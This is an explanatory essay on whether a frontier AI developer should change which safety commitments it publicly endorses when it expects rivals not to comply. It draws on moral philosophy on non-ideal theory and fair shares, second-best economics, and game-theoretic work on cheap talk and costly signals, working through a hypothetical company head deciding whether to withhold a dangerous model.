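# Should expected non-compliance change which AI safety commitments one publicly endorses?

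## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI safety measures are steps that developers and governments take to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or guarding it against theft. Like arms control and climate policy, many of these measures protect people well only if nearly everyone adopts them, and whoever adopts them alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Someone who thinks everyone should adopt such a measure, but expects some developers to ignore it, has to decide what to say about it in public.

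Take the head of a company that has just trained a model able to help people with modest scientific training make a biological weapon. She thinks that every frontier developer (a company building the most capable AI models of its time) should hold such a model back until tests show that its safeguards work. Two rivals are close behind her, and she expects both to release their models as soon as they are ready. She could say:

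- that all developers should hold such models back, while promising nothing about her own ("all should");
- that her company will hold its model back whatever the rivals do ("we will regardless");
- that her company will hold back if the rivals do ("we will if they do");
- that developers should do something weaker, which the rivals might accept, such as publishing their test results;
- nothing.

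Companies mix these forms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework that the developer of the Claude models uses to manage catastrophic risks, has a table that lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can do the work of a company's own researchers, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that its models, whether used or stolen, will not make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by leading states. Anthropic's own plans for that point are more modest and include ambitious research projects on security. For the nearer danger of AI that helps novices make chemical or biological weapons, it commits to keeping its protections at least as strong as they are now. In an appendix, it also commits to following the industry-wide recommendations where it can be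 confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A commitment can also change form over time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, an earlier version of the policy presented some of the current industry-wide recommendations as things Anthropic would do on its own.

### Endorsing, committing and complying

An endorsement is a public statement that people should adopt a policy, whether or not the speaker adopts it alone. A commitment is a public promise about the speaker's own future conduct. It is unilateral if it holds whatever others do, and conditional if it holds only when named others do the same or some other stated condition is met. Compliance is doing what the policy requires. A company may hold its model back without having promised to, or promise to and then release it. Its head may also sincerely argue for a general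 rule that the company will not follow alone.

Expected non-compliance affects the case for each differently. Suppose the company head puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack over the next few years at 10 per cent if all three companies release their models, 9 per cent if she alone holds hers back, and 1 per cent if all three hold back. The case for "All should" depends on the difference between 10 and 1 per cent, and her forecast about the rivals changes neither figure. Once she is sure that the rivals will release, the case for "We will regardless" depends on whether reducing the risk from 10 to 9 per cent justifies what her company gives up.

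One percentage point may still be worth having when the harm is that large. But the figure for holding back alone could also be above 10. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. If that is right, the figure might be 11, and a unilateral commitment would do harm even though the endorsement was still correct. A conditional commitment, "we will if they do", avoids this risk. If the rivals are certain to refuse, however, it never binds her, and its value lies in the chance that her forecast is wrong or that the offer itself changes what they do.

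Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, argues that an agent's foreseeable failure to do something mostly does not affect what that agent ought to do. If someone told to save a drowning child replies "I can't", that may refute the claim that they ought to, but "I'm not going to" does not. An agent's foreseeable failure can, however, change what other agents ought to do. Enoch imagines a professor who always puts off refereeing papers, and an assistant who decides whether to accept a journal's request on the professor's behalf. The professor ought to accept and do the work on time, but the assistant, knowing that the work will be late, ought to decline. Similarly, the rivals' expected refusal does not show that they are permitted to release their models, but it may well change what the company head ought to do with hers.

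The endorsement "All developers should hold back" can mean that the whole group should do so together, or that each developer should do so whatever the rest do. Expected non-compliance doesn't refute the claim about the group, but it may refute the claim about each developer. If the company head means the group, and her listeners hear a claim about each company, they will think her a hypocrite when she later releases her own model. Even a true and clearly worded endorsement may be unwise, because making it publicly can harm the speaker and affect what others expect and do.

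Compliance comes later, when the company head no longer has to forecast whether her rivals will release their models, because she can see whether they have. A promise also gives her a reason to hold back that an endorsement alone would not, because other people may have relied on it. She should therefore decide, before promising anything unilaterally, whether she would really keep the promise in the world she expects.

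### Ideal and non-ideal theory

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) mainly asks which principles would govern a society whose members all act justly and do their part in upholding just institutions. He calls this strict compliance theory. Partial compliance theory studies how to deal with injustice, and includes punishment, just war and civil disobedience. Ideal theory assumes strict compliance and favourable circumstances. Non-ideal theory is worked out after an ideal has been chosen, and covers the principles to adopt under less favourable conditions, whether these result from natural limits, historical accidents or other people's injustice. Rawls grants that the problems of partial compliance are "the pressing and urgent matters", but he begins with ideal theory because he thinks nothing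 else gives a systematic grasp of them. Many later philosophers reject this claim.

Philosophers use the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory for three different contrasts, which Valentini (2012) sets out in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*: full against partial compliance, utopian against realistic theory, and theory of the end state against theory of the transition. The first contrast is relevant to the company head. Here, ideal theory concerns which principles or institutions would be right if everyone complied with them, and non-ideal theory concerns what to do when some people will not comply or circumstances are unfavourable. "All should hold back" is a conclusion of ideal theory. Non-ideal theory covers what her company should do once the rivals have released their models, and what she should say beforehand. It also covers most ordinary policy-making. In *Why Strict Compliance?*,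 May (2021) defends the strict compliance assumption for principles of fair cooperation, but accepts that a case for a tax code or a speed limit should not presume that everyone will obey it. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) applies the same requirement to AI policy.

### Kinds of non-compliance

Non-compliance is failure to do what a policy requires. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, observe that it can be more or less widespread, can be more or less severe depending on how important the requirement is, and can have quite different causes. Some writers use the term only for wrongful conduct, while others use it for any conduct that falls short of the standard, even if innocent. With AI safety measures, it helps to know whether a party ever accepted the policy and whether that party could have carried it out.

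Suppose one rival signs a joint pledge to hold back dangerous models, then secretly sells access to one. It has defected by breaking its word, perhaps after the others gave something up in return. The second rival never signs, so it has abstained. Releasing a dangerous model may still be wrong, but it would not break a promise. May argues that members of a genuinely cooperative scheme are accountable to one another, so each has the standing to demand that the others follow the scheme's rules. A signatory could make that demand of the company that defected. It would have to appeal to something more general, such as the danger to the public, to object to the outsider's release.

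The practical difference is at least as large. Abstention is usually open, so a speaker can allow for it in advance, for instance by proposing a rule that takes effect only when enough developers have joined. Defectors have strong reason to hide what they are doing, so a speaker who expects defection has to consider penalties and verification, which is how parties check that others are complying.

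Parties may fail to comply because they are unable to or because they are unwilling. In *The Law of Peoples*, his later book on international justice, Rawls distinguishes regimes that refuse to comply with reasonable principles from societies whose history and economic circumstances make a well-ordered government "difficult if not impossible". The distinction applies to AI because a small developer may lack the staff and computing power to run the tests that a large one runs every month. It also affects whether an endorsement is true, since on Enoch's account "I can't" may defeat an "ought" but "I won't" does not. If some parties cannot follow a rule, the rule may need changing or those parties may need help, whereas if they are merely unwilling, the rule may be right and need only more pressure to comply.

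In practice people blur the line between being unable and being unwilling to comply, sometimes to their own advantage. In February 2026 the employee who led the drafting of Anthropic's revised policy wrote a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, about the old policy, which seemed to require protecting more capable models from theft by state-backed attackers, possibly within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic could therefore have complied, but the employee thought it should not make that sacrifice alone. "We cannot" here meant "we cannot while keeping up with the others", which is at least as much unwillingness as inability.

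Unwillingness, too, has more than one source. Some developers would release a dangerous model whatever their rivals did, while others would hold back if they trusted the rest to do so. Rawls thinks this lack of trust can arise even in a well-ordered society, whose members share a sense of justice and want to follow the rules. They may suspect that some are not doing their part and feel tempted not to do theirs, so he doubts that a voluntary income tax could last. The company head may be in this position, and for all she knows, her two rivals may be too. In that case, each of the three expects non-compliance from companies that would comply if they trusted the others to.

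### Kinds of speaker

The effect of a statement depends on who makes it. The company head has a model to hold back, so when she says that all developers should hold theirs back, listeners will ask what she plans to do. If she answers that she will not act alone, she is consistent, but she gives her rivals little information to act on. If she avoids the question, people may think she has made a commitment when she hasn't.

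A government that can make and enforce law can partly control the non-compliance it expects. Kugelberg and Stemplowska distinguish asking what people who mean to comply should do, given that others will not, from asking how to design requirements for people who are prone to fall short. A legislator mostly faces the second question, so expected non-compliance is a reason to add inspections and fines, and only sometimes a reason to ask for less. Rawls argues that a public system of penalties also reassures people who are willing to comply, by removing their grounds for thinking that others are not complying. In AI, California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its revised policy. Publishing a framework is much less demanding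 than holding back a model, and no legislature can bind developers outside its jurisdiction. A government dealing with foreign governments is in much the same position as the company head, because it can restrain itself but can only ask the others to do the same.

Citizens and researchers outside the companies can neither comply nor enforce. They have no model to withhold, so rivals cannot make their restraint pointless or disadvantageous, and most of the reasons that might stop the company head from promising to act alone do not apply to them. They still have to consider whether the endorsement is true, whether it will do any good, and whether people will be less willing to listen to them later if everyone ignores the call. When they say "all should", they are often also asking governments for a law, and the prediction that companies will not comply voluntarily is then part of the argument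 for that law.

### Where the evidence lies

Philosophy can separate these possibilities, but we need evidence from past statements of this kind to estimate how often an endorsement persuades reluctant parties to join, or how often a unilateral promise is kept when first seriously tested. Companies' promises about AI are the closest evidence, though the record is only a few years long and many outcomes are still open. Arms control and climate policy offer a longer record. In both fields, governments called for restraint that would bring its full benefit only if others joined in, often while expecting some of them to cheat or stay out, and historians can compare what those governments said with what they and their rivals then did. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect, because a nuclear explosion is easier to detect than a training run and states face different pressures from companies.

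Four questions make it possible to compare such different episodes. What did the speaker endorse, and did a commitment come with it? What non-compliance did the speaker expect, and from whom? What did the parties then do? What did the statement change? The last question is the hardest to answer because it requires judging what the others would have done if the speaker had asked for less or kept quiet.

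## Philosophical arguments about duties when others do not comply

Philosophers have argued for centuries over problems like the company head's, usually through examples such as neighbours without a government, surgeons who would rather play golf, or adults beside a pond full of drowning children. Most of these arguments concern what a person must do when others fail to do their part, rather than what that person should say, and the two questions can have different answers.

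### Hobbes: wanting a rule and acting on it

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes lists "laws of nature", rules that he thinks people need in order to live at peace, such as keeping agreements, showing gratitude and treating others as equals. He argues that people are always bound in conscience (*in foro interno*) to want these laws to take effect, but are not always bound to act on them (*in foro externo*). Someone who behaved modestly and kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others", and Hobbes thinks that rules meant to preserve people cannot require that.

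On this view the company head must want all developers to hold back, but she need not hold back alone if that would ruin her. Hobbes also requires "an unfeigned and constant endeavour", so she would fall short if she praised the rule in speeches but did nothing to bring it about. She could press for a law, pay for work on verification, or offer to hold back if her rivals do. She loses her excuse once she has "sufficient security" that they will comply. Hobbes writes that anyone who still breaks the rules at that point is seeking war.

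The exception is narrow. Hobbes has "certain ruin" in mind, and a company that releases its model six months late may lose customers without going under. An early release also mostly endangers people outside the company, and the company's self-preservation does little to justify putting them at risk. The exception is easy to abuse as well, because all three companies can claim that they lack security, and each may be sincere. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign with the power to punish, but companies in different countries do not share one.

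Hobbes is stricter about promises. He notes that some people think they need not keep promises to heretics or habitual promise-breakers. He replies that if a person's fault is serious enough to cancel an agreement, it should have been serious enough to prevent it. By the same reasoning, if the company head promises to hold back "regardless" while expecting her rivals to release, she cannot later use their releases as an excuse. To have that excuse, she would have had to write the exception into the promise.

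### The theory of the second best

Hobbes worries that doing one's part alone is bad for whoever does it, but it can also be bad for everyone else. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for full efficiency, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey sums up the result by saying that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context.

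Kugelberg and Stemplowska borrow a simpler example from the philosopher David Estlund. Pill A cures your pain but causes nausea that is worse than the pain, and pill B stops the nausea. You should take both. If the pharmacy has run out of pill B, taking pill A alone is closer to the ideal treatment than taking nothing, but it leaves you worse off. The political theorist Robert Goodin made a related point in *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995). Someone whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce may prefer an old black Rolls to a new silver Ford if the ideal car isn't for sale, even though the Ford matches the ideal in more respects.

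AI policies can interact in the same way as the pills. Suppose the ideal policy has two parts: developers hold dangerous models back, and they publish everything they learn from testing them, including the questions that drew out useful answers about weapons. While nobody outside can use the models, publication mainly helps other people to design safeguards. Once anyone can use them, it also tells attackers what to ask. The chance of a mass-casualty attack might then look like this:

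| | Secret test results | Public test results |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies hold back | 1% | 0.5% |
| All three companies release | 10% | 12% |

If all three developers release, publishing brings them a step closer to the ideal but raises the risk by two percentage points. "Developers should publish" is then bad advice, even though "developers should hold back and publish" is still right.

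Lipsey and Lancaster removed the presumption that partial steps help, but they did not show that such steps usually harm, so one has to work out how the parts interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the ideal nor the true second best is achievable, meeting the ideal conditions piecemeal is still the best policy in quite general circumstances. If Ng is right, a company head who knows nothing about the interactions should do her part. Lipsey disputes Ng's argument, and on his view she has no such default. In practice she usually knows something about the interactions. For example, checking the identity of customers who want help with virology makes her own model safer whatever her rivals do, while publishing the dangerous questions helps only if they hold back.

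In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, Wiens extends the theorem from policies to the abstract principles behind them, so endorsing general principles instead of policies does not avoid the problem. For example, "Be as open as possible about risks" may be a good principle only if people also follow other principles that they are in fact ignoring.

### Predicting one's own failure and other people's

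Enoch's example of a professor who never referees on time is a variant of a well-known case called Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. In the case, a graduate student needs comments on a paper before presenting it at a job interview. If the professor agrees to review the paper and does, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to review the paper, but she would not do it if she agreed to.

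Actualists think that what people ought to do depends partly on what they would actually do next, so they say the professor should decline. Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions open to her. But if she agrees and then doesn't follow through, the student ends up with nothing. The actualist answer also has a problem, because it lets her own laziness release her from a duty.

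Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, whose 1986 version of the story is about a book review, tried to ease this conflict. On their view, the professor ought to agree and do the work, but it does not follow that she ought to agree. This rejects a standard principle of the logic of obligation, that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Estlund (2017), in *Prime Justice*, takes up their point and adds that the two duties are not equally basic. The duty to decline exists only because the professor fails to do the work, whereas the duty to agree and do the work holds either way.

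In all these versions, the failure is the professor's own, whereas the company head is mainly predicting what other people will do. The two camps have little to disagree about in her case, because possibilists rank only the series of actions that the agent herself can perform, and these do not include her rivals' actions. Apart from any influence she has over her rivals, a possibilist can treat their releases as part of her circumstances and advise her to do the best she can in them.

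The dispute matters more if she doubts her own company. Suppose she expects that in a year, with money running short, it will release the model whatever she has promised. It would be best to promise and keep the promise, and worst to promise and then break it, because regulators would have relied on her word and prepared nothing else. A possibilist would tell her to promise, and an actualist would tell her not to. But the board may replace her and investors may force the release, so some of the predicted failure belongs to other people, and even a possibilist can take that part as given. She may also have an option that the professor lacks, such as giving an outside body the power to block a release. If so, her doubts are a reason to bind the company before she promises anything.

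*Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020), a summary of Estlund's book on how demanding a theory of justice may be, describes a case in which each person's failure depends on the other's. A patient will die painlessly unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitching would make the death agonizing. Both doctors are going golfing whether or not the other attends to the patient. Slice should not cut, since nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch. Neither seems to be breaking a duty, yet the patient dies when together they could easily have prevented it.

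Estlund's solution is a "plural requirement", which falls on no single agent. It holds when Slice must cut if Patch will stitch, Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, and both ought to happen. "All developers should hold back" may be a requirement of this kind. If so, the company head can sincerely endorse it without being obliged to hold back alone.

That result is uncomfortable, because three companies that all release dangerous models could each claim to have broken no duty. But the companies can differ in a way that Slice and Patch do not, since both doctors would play golf whatever the other did. A company head who would hold back if her rivals did is in a better moral position than one who would release regardless, even though both release their models. One way she can show that she would hold back is to make a conditional commitment that others can hold her to.

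### Estlund on "won't" and "can't"

Estlund's main claim is that a theory of justice is not defective merely because no society will ever live up to it. Like Enoch, he distinguishes what people won't do from what they can't do. He could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, for example, but he won't. He also describes Messy Bill, who is so selfish that he cannot bring himself to take out his rubbish. We would not think this excuses Bill, and it would not excuse everyone else if they were all like him. In an earlier article, *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund observes that when people will not meet a standard, this may count against their behaviour rather than against the standard. "The other companies will never agree" is therefore not, by itself, an objection to "all developers should hold back".

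Even a real inability to comply can be a weak excuse if the agent caused it. In *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction*, Southwood changes the story so that Bill has programmed a robot to defeat any attempt he makes to dispose of his rubbish properly. Bill is now unable to do it, but Southwood argues that if selfishness does not excuse him in the original story, the robot does not excuse him in this one. The same reasoning applies to a developer that cannot afford to pause because it signed computing contracts that assume constant growth, at least if it could have foreseen the problem.

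A common objection to Estlund is that a theory of full justice does not tell people what to do, given how they will actually behave. He partly concedes this. He says he is not defending practical proposals, and Southwood quotes his remark that being unrealistic is "a vice of proposals but not a vice of principles". Estlund argues that knowledge of justice, like higher mathematics and cosmology, can be worth having without practical use. This is not much help to a company head with a model ready to release. An endorsement is usually closer to a proposal than to a principle, so Estlund's argument does more to defend the truth of what she believes than the wisdom of announcing it.

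Knowing what full compliance would achieve does help with decisions. It shows how much is lost through non-compliance, which in her case is the difference between 10 and 1 per cent. Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that it can help people choose between two modest reforms that lead in different directions, such as partnerships between private and state schools and more money for state-school teachers. They also say that anyone planning for partial compliance should consider what happens if people behave better than expected, since "they might just do it".

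Work on political feasibility makes the reply to Estlund more precise. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, from soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture. Hard constraints rule a proposal out, while soft ones make success less likely to varying degrees and can be changed. The rivals' reluctance is a soft constraint, so it affects which version of the policy to pursue, and how and when to pursue it, but does not make universal restraint impossible. Gilabert also argues that people can have duties to make more things feasible, which here might mean developing ways to verify what happens in rivals' data centres.

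Writers on AI have drawn on this debate, but rarely to discuss compliance. Allan Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance (2018) covers the institutions people would want for advanced AI in a part on ideal governance, and leaves rivalry between companies and states mostly to a separate part on politics. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that the training of chatbots is already non-ideal, because engineers collect judgements about which of two answers is better without describing a perfectly just machine. Pattison mentions that some philosophers define non-ideal theory by giving up the assumption of full compliance, but chooses a different definition. *Nirvana AI Governance* addresses compliance more directly, rejecting arguments for AI policies that presume everyone will obey them. Few writers discuss which policies a developer should publicly support when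 it expects its rivals to ignore them.

### Fair shares and other people's failures

When others fail to do their part, a person's own duty may grow, shrink or stay the same. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss these possibilities using an example from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning, and each of the ten adults on the shore could save them all. If everyone helps, each adult needs to save only one child, but nine adults walk away. On one view, the last adult must save all ten children as long as the burden is reasonable, just as she would have to if a fallen tree had kept the other adults from helping.

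Liam Murphy disagrees in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He thinks that duties to help belong to the group of people able to help, so each person owes only the fair share they would owe if everyone contributed. That share stays the same when others fail to contribute. David Miller reaches a similar view by stressing that the adults who left, unlike a tree, are responsible for what they did. It seems wrong to require the remaining adult to make up for their failure.

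Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise two difficulties for Murphy. If the adults arrive one at a time, there is no obvious moment at which to fix the shares. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, each of the other nine apparently still has a duty to rescue a child, though none are left to save. If their duties then lapse, other people's conduct does affect a person's share. Murphy allows that the limit may not apply to some emergencies.

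Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside a version in which saving even one child requires all ten adults. In that version, one adult acting alone would save no one, so the duty to attempt the rescue alone presumably disappears. The company head does not know which version her situation resembles. Holding back alone might lower the risk by a point, have no effect, or raise it.

Murphy applies his limit only to duties to help, so it supports her less than it seems to. Each person has a duty not to harm others, whatever anyone else does. Releasing a model that helps people make a biological weapon is closer to harming than to failing to help, even though an attacker must act before anyone is hurt. If so, she cannot excuse a release by saying that her company has been as careful as the average developer. The limit applies more naturally to questions about extra work, such as whether her company must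 also pay for defences against dangers from its rivals' models.

Climate ethics offers a wider range of responses than doing more, the same or less. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, starts from the idea that a fair scheme gives everyone the protection they are owed and divides the work justly, provided that everyone does their part. When some fail, somebody has to lose out. Either people get less protection, or others carry more than their share. Caney lists six ways to respond:

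| Response | Example from climate policy | What it might mean for the company head |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the target | Settle for a less ambitious limit on warming | Call for published safety tests instead of a hold on releases |
| Reallocate responsibilities | Cut emissions further to make up for those who have not | Pay for defences against rivals' models too |
| Shift burdens onto third parties | Build hydroelectric dams that displace indigenous people | Support access rules that also shut out honest biologists |
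| Shift burdens onto non-compliers | Let victims of climate change impose costs on them | Support threatened countries that block the rivals' services |
| Compromise other moral ideals | Flood a valley of great natural value to generate power | Keep secret some research that scientists would normally share |
| Change the incentives | Subsidise clean technology | Lobby for inspections and fines |

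Caney argues that the right response to non-compliance depends on what each agent can do and how much it would have to give up. Telling a Bangladeshi villager to reduce emissions further would be implausible, but telling a wealthy American to do so might be right. In AI, a small developer might have little to offer beyond lobbying, while a large one could pay for defences and a government could impose the fines itself. Caney also says that we must count each response's side effects on other interests, such as the effect on food prices when countries turn to biofuels. If an AI rule slowed medical research, we would have to count that too.

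### Rules for an ideal world

Some moral theories judge rules by what would happen if everyone accepted them. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit discusses what he calls the ideal world objection to such theories. If everyone followed the rule "never use violence", there would be no wars, but if only some people follow it, the rest can conquer them. A rule can therefore be ideal if everyone accepts it and disastrous in the actual world. "Hold back dangerous models, whatever others do" could be such a rule.

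The obvious repair, changing the rule to "never use violence unless others have attacked, and then use no more than defence requires", creates a new problem that Parfit notices. If everyone accepts the rule, nobody attacks, so the exception never applies, and a monstrous exception passes the test as easily as a sensible one. "Never use violence unless others have, in which case kill as many people as you can" would pass, and so would "hold back unless a rival releases, and then release everything without safeguards".

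Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), instead imagines that about 90 per cent of each new generation accepts the rules. Good rules must also deal with the remaining 10 per cent, and Hooker includes a strong requirement to prevent disasters. Critics have asked why the figure should be 90 rather than 80 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is particularly unhelpful for AI, because when only three companies matter, one refusal brings acceptance down to two-thirds. Michael Ridge (2006) proposes judging a rule by its average results across every level of acceptance. Parfit's own solution is to favour rules that would be good if everyone followed them, and also if any smaller number of people did.

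With three companies, the company head can do this by estimating the risk when none, one, two or all of them hold back. She then has to write the part of a conditional commitment that people tend to leave vague, which is what she will do if the others refuse. "We will hold back if they do" leaves this out, even though she expects them to refuse. She could add that in that case she will still hold back for as long as this lowers the risk, and afterwards release the model only with the strongest safeguards available.

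### Endorsing a second choice

Suppose the company head decides that her rivals might agree to publish their test results but will never agree to hold back releases, so she calls only for publication. If publication would help even while everyone releases, then "developers should publish their test results" is true. But when people ask an expert what it would take to prevent an attack, they will assume that the measure she names is roughly what she thinks is needed. If she thinks it is nowhere near enough, she is misleading them, even though her statement is true. The setting matters, since nobody expects a comment on a bill about publication to contain all of her views. She has no general duty to volunteer every opinion, but she may not suggest that the weaker policy is sufficient or deny that she would prefer the stronger one.

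The company head can avoid the problem by saying both that developers should all hold back and that, if they won't, they should at least publish. Southwood imagines telling Bill that he really ought to dump his rubbish properly, but that if he isn't going to, he should at least pay someone to clean up from time to time. Southwood tentatively suggests that this may be the right way to recommend something very unlikely. Estlund notes a similar signal in ordinary speech, when we say that the professor ought to decline, "but only because" he will not do the work.

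Stating the first choice has drawbacks. Rivals may go straight to the easier option, and opponents may resist publication because they see it as the first step towards a ban. Posner, in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, raises a stronger worry about climate treaties. He and David Weisbach argue that a treaty is feasible only if each country judges that it would gain from it, and he objects to advocates and officials who insist on a fair treaty instead. His worry applies mainly to refusing to sign anything less than the ideal, and less to signing a lesser agreement while saying that it falls short.

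A separate question is whether to endorse a policy that would do harm if only some developers followed it. Southwood points out that even when people ought to do something, recommending it can be a mistake, because the recommendation may backfire or make no difference, or the speaker may have no standing to give it. On the other hand, an unrealistic recommendation can prompt people to do something smaller, or show that others will not tolerate their behaviour. It also matters whether partial compliance helps or does harm. Speed limits save lives even though many drivers break them, whereas surgery without stitches is worse than no surgery.

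In the more pessimistic version of the opening example, the risk is 10 per cent if all three companies release, 11 per cent if one careful company holds back alone, and 1 per cent if all three hold back. Suppose a public call for restraint would make it two percentage points likelier that all three hold back, and ten points likelier that one does so alone. The greater chance of full restraint lowers the overall risk by 0.18 points and the greater chance of lone restraint raises it by 0.10, so the call does more good than harm. If it made full restraint only one point likelier, it would do slightly more harm than good. She can remove most of that harm by instead calling on developers to hold back once all three have agreed to. With either wording, the answer depends on how much the call changes the odds, and not only on how likely her rivals are to refuse. If it changes them enough, she could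 be right to speak even when she is 95 per cent sure that her rivals will refuse.

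## How a public endorsement can change what others do

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps explain how a public call for restraint could make others more or less likely to join.

### Two games with one rival

Suppose, for simplicity, that the company head has only one rival. Each company must choose whether to restrain itself or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for her, all things considered. The rival's payoffs mirror hers.

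| Her choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 1 |

The games differ only in what a company gets by racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 5, perhaps because it captures the market. Racing is then one point better whatever the rival does: 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both companies race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. Convincing the company head that her rival will hold back does not help, because she would still do better by racing.

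In the assurance game, racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the company fears the disaster more than it values the lead. The company now wants to match its rival. If the chance that the rival restrains itself is *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, racing is worth more (1.8 against 1.6), and at 60 per cent, restraint is worth more (2.4 against 2.2). A statement that raised the company's estimate of *p* from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore change its best choice without changing the technology, the market or the law.

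The prisoner's dilemma describes the rival that would race whatever she did, and the assurance game describes the one that races only because it doesn't trust her. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. But the subject alone doesn't determine which game companies are playing. If good evidence of danger lowered the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, it would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Explaining why a model is dangerous may therefore achieve more than only announcing an intention.

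### Aumann's objection

Even in the assurance game, it is not obvious why anyone should believe the statement. A rival that plans to race still wants the company head to restrain herself, because it gets 3 if she does and only 1 if she races. It will therefore say "we will restrain ourselves" whether or not it means it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to cooperate then "conveys no information about what the players will do".

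How serious this is depends on how often racers lie. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival will hold back, and that a company planning to hold back always says so. If racers say so just as often, the statement is no evidence either way and she should stay at 40 per cent. If they say so only two-thirds as often, she should move to 50 per cent, at which point restraint is as good as racing. She should reach 60 per cent only if fewer than half of racers make the same promise.

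Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one member of an anonymous pair wrote the other a message stating their intended move, and then both chose. Mutual cooperation paid 90 each and mutual caution 70 each, while someone who cooperated alone got between 0 and 50, depending on the version. Players therefore had to be at least 67 to 88 per cent sure of their partner for cooperation to be the better bet, which is more than the company head needs. Pairs reached mutual cooperation 16 per cent of the time without messages and 86 per cent of the time with them.

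The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection is much stronger if the sender picks a move before writing the message. When Charness had senders pick their move first, mutual cooperation fell to 38 per cent. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate and only about a tenth of those did.

Clark, Kay and Sefton got a much less encouraging result in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (a 1997 working paper, published in a journal in 2001). They had 160 people in Manchester play two games, either with or without first announcing their intentions to each other by computer. In one game the cautious move earned the same whatever the partner did, so a cautious player had no reason to lie, and announcements raised mutual cooperation from 2 to 70 per cent. In the other game a cautious player gained if the partner cooperated,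 as Aumann's objection requires, and announcements raised mutual cooperation only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent. On 130 occasions in that game both players announced that they would cooperate, and on 32 of those both did.

The payoffs do not explain the difference between the two studies, because 84 per cent of pairs cooperated when Charness used the Manchester payoffs with written messages from one player. The difference may be due to who sent messages, whether they were handwritten or sent as computer text, or which students took part. Talk can help a great deal or only a little in an assurance game, and the experiments do not show which to expect between AI companies. Companies have reputations to protect, which anonymous students do not, but they also stand to lose far more by trusting the wrong rival.

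Charness's reversed order has a fairly direct parallel in AI. A promise to hold a model back is more informative if the company makes it before deciding than if it has already quietly set a release date, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the company has decided. What the company did last time may be better evidence. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich compared messages with information about a partner's previous move in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*. Messages helped more in games where players had reason to tell the truth, and seeing past behaviour helped more where they had reason to lie.

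### Making a promise expensive to fake

A speaker can answer Aumann's objection with a costly signal, an act that would not benefit someone who lacked the intention it is meant to show. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a promise that voters would punish them for abandoning. They sink costs by spending resources at the start, for example by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

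Suppose the company head makes a public promise not to race, and would lose 2 points through refunds and resignations if she broke it. In the assurance game, she now gets 1 instead of 3 if she races alone, and −1 instead of 1 if both race, so restraint is better for her whatever the rival does. The rival can see this, and it prefers the 4 it gets by joining her to the 3 it gets by racing alone, so her unilateral commitment leads both sides to show restraint.

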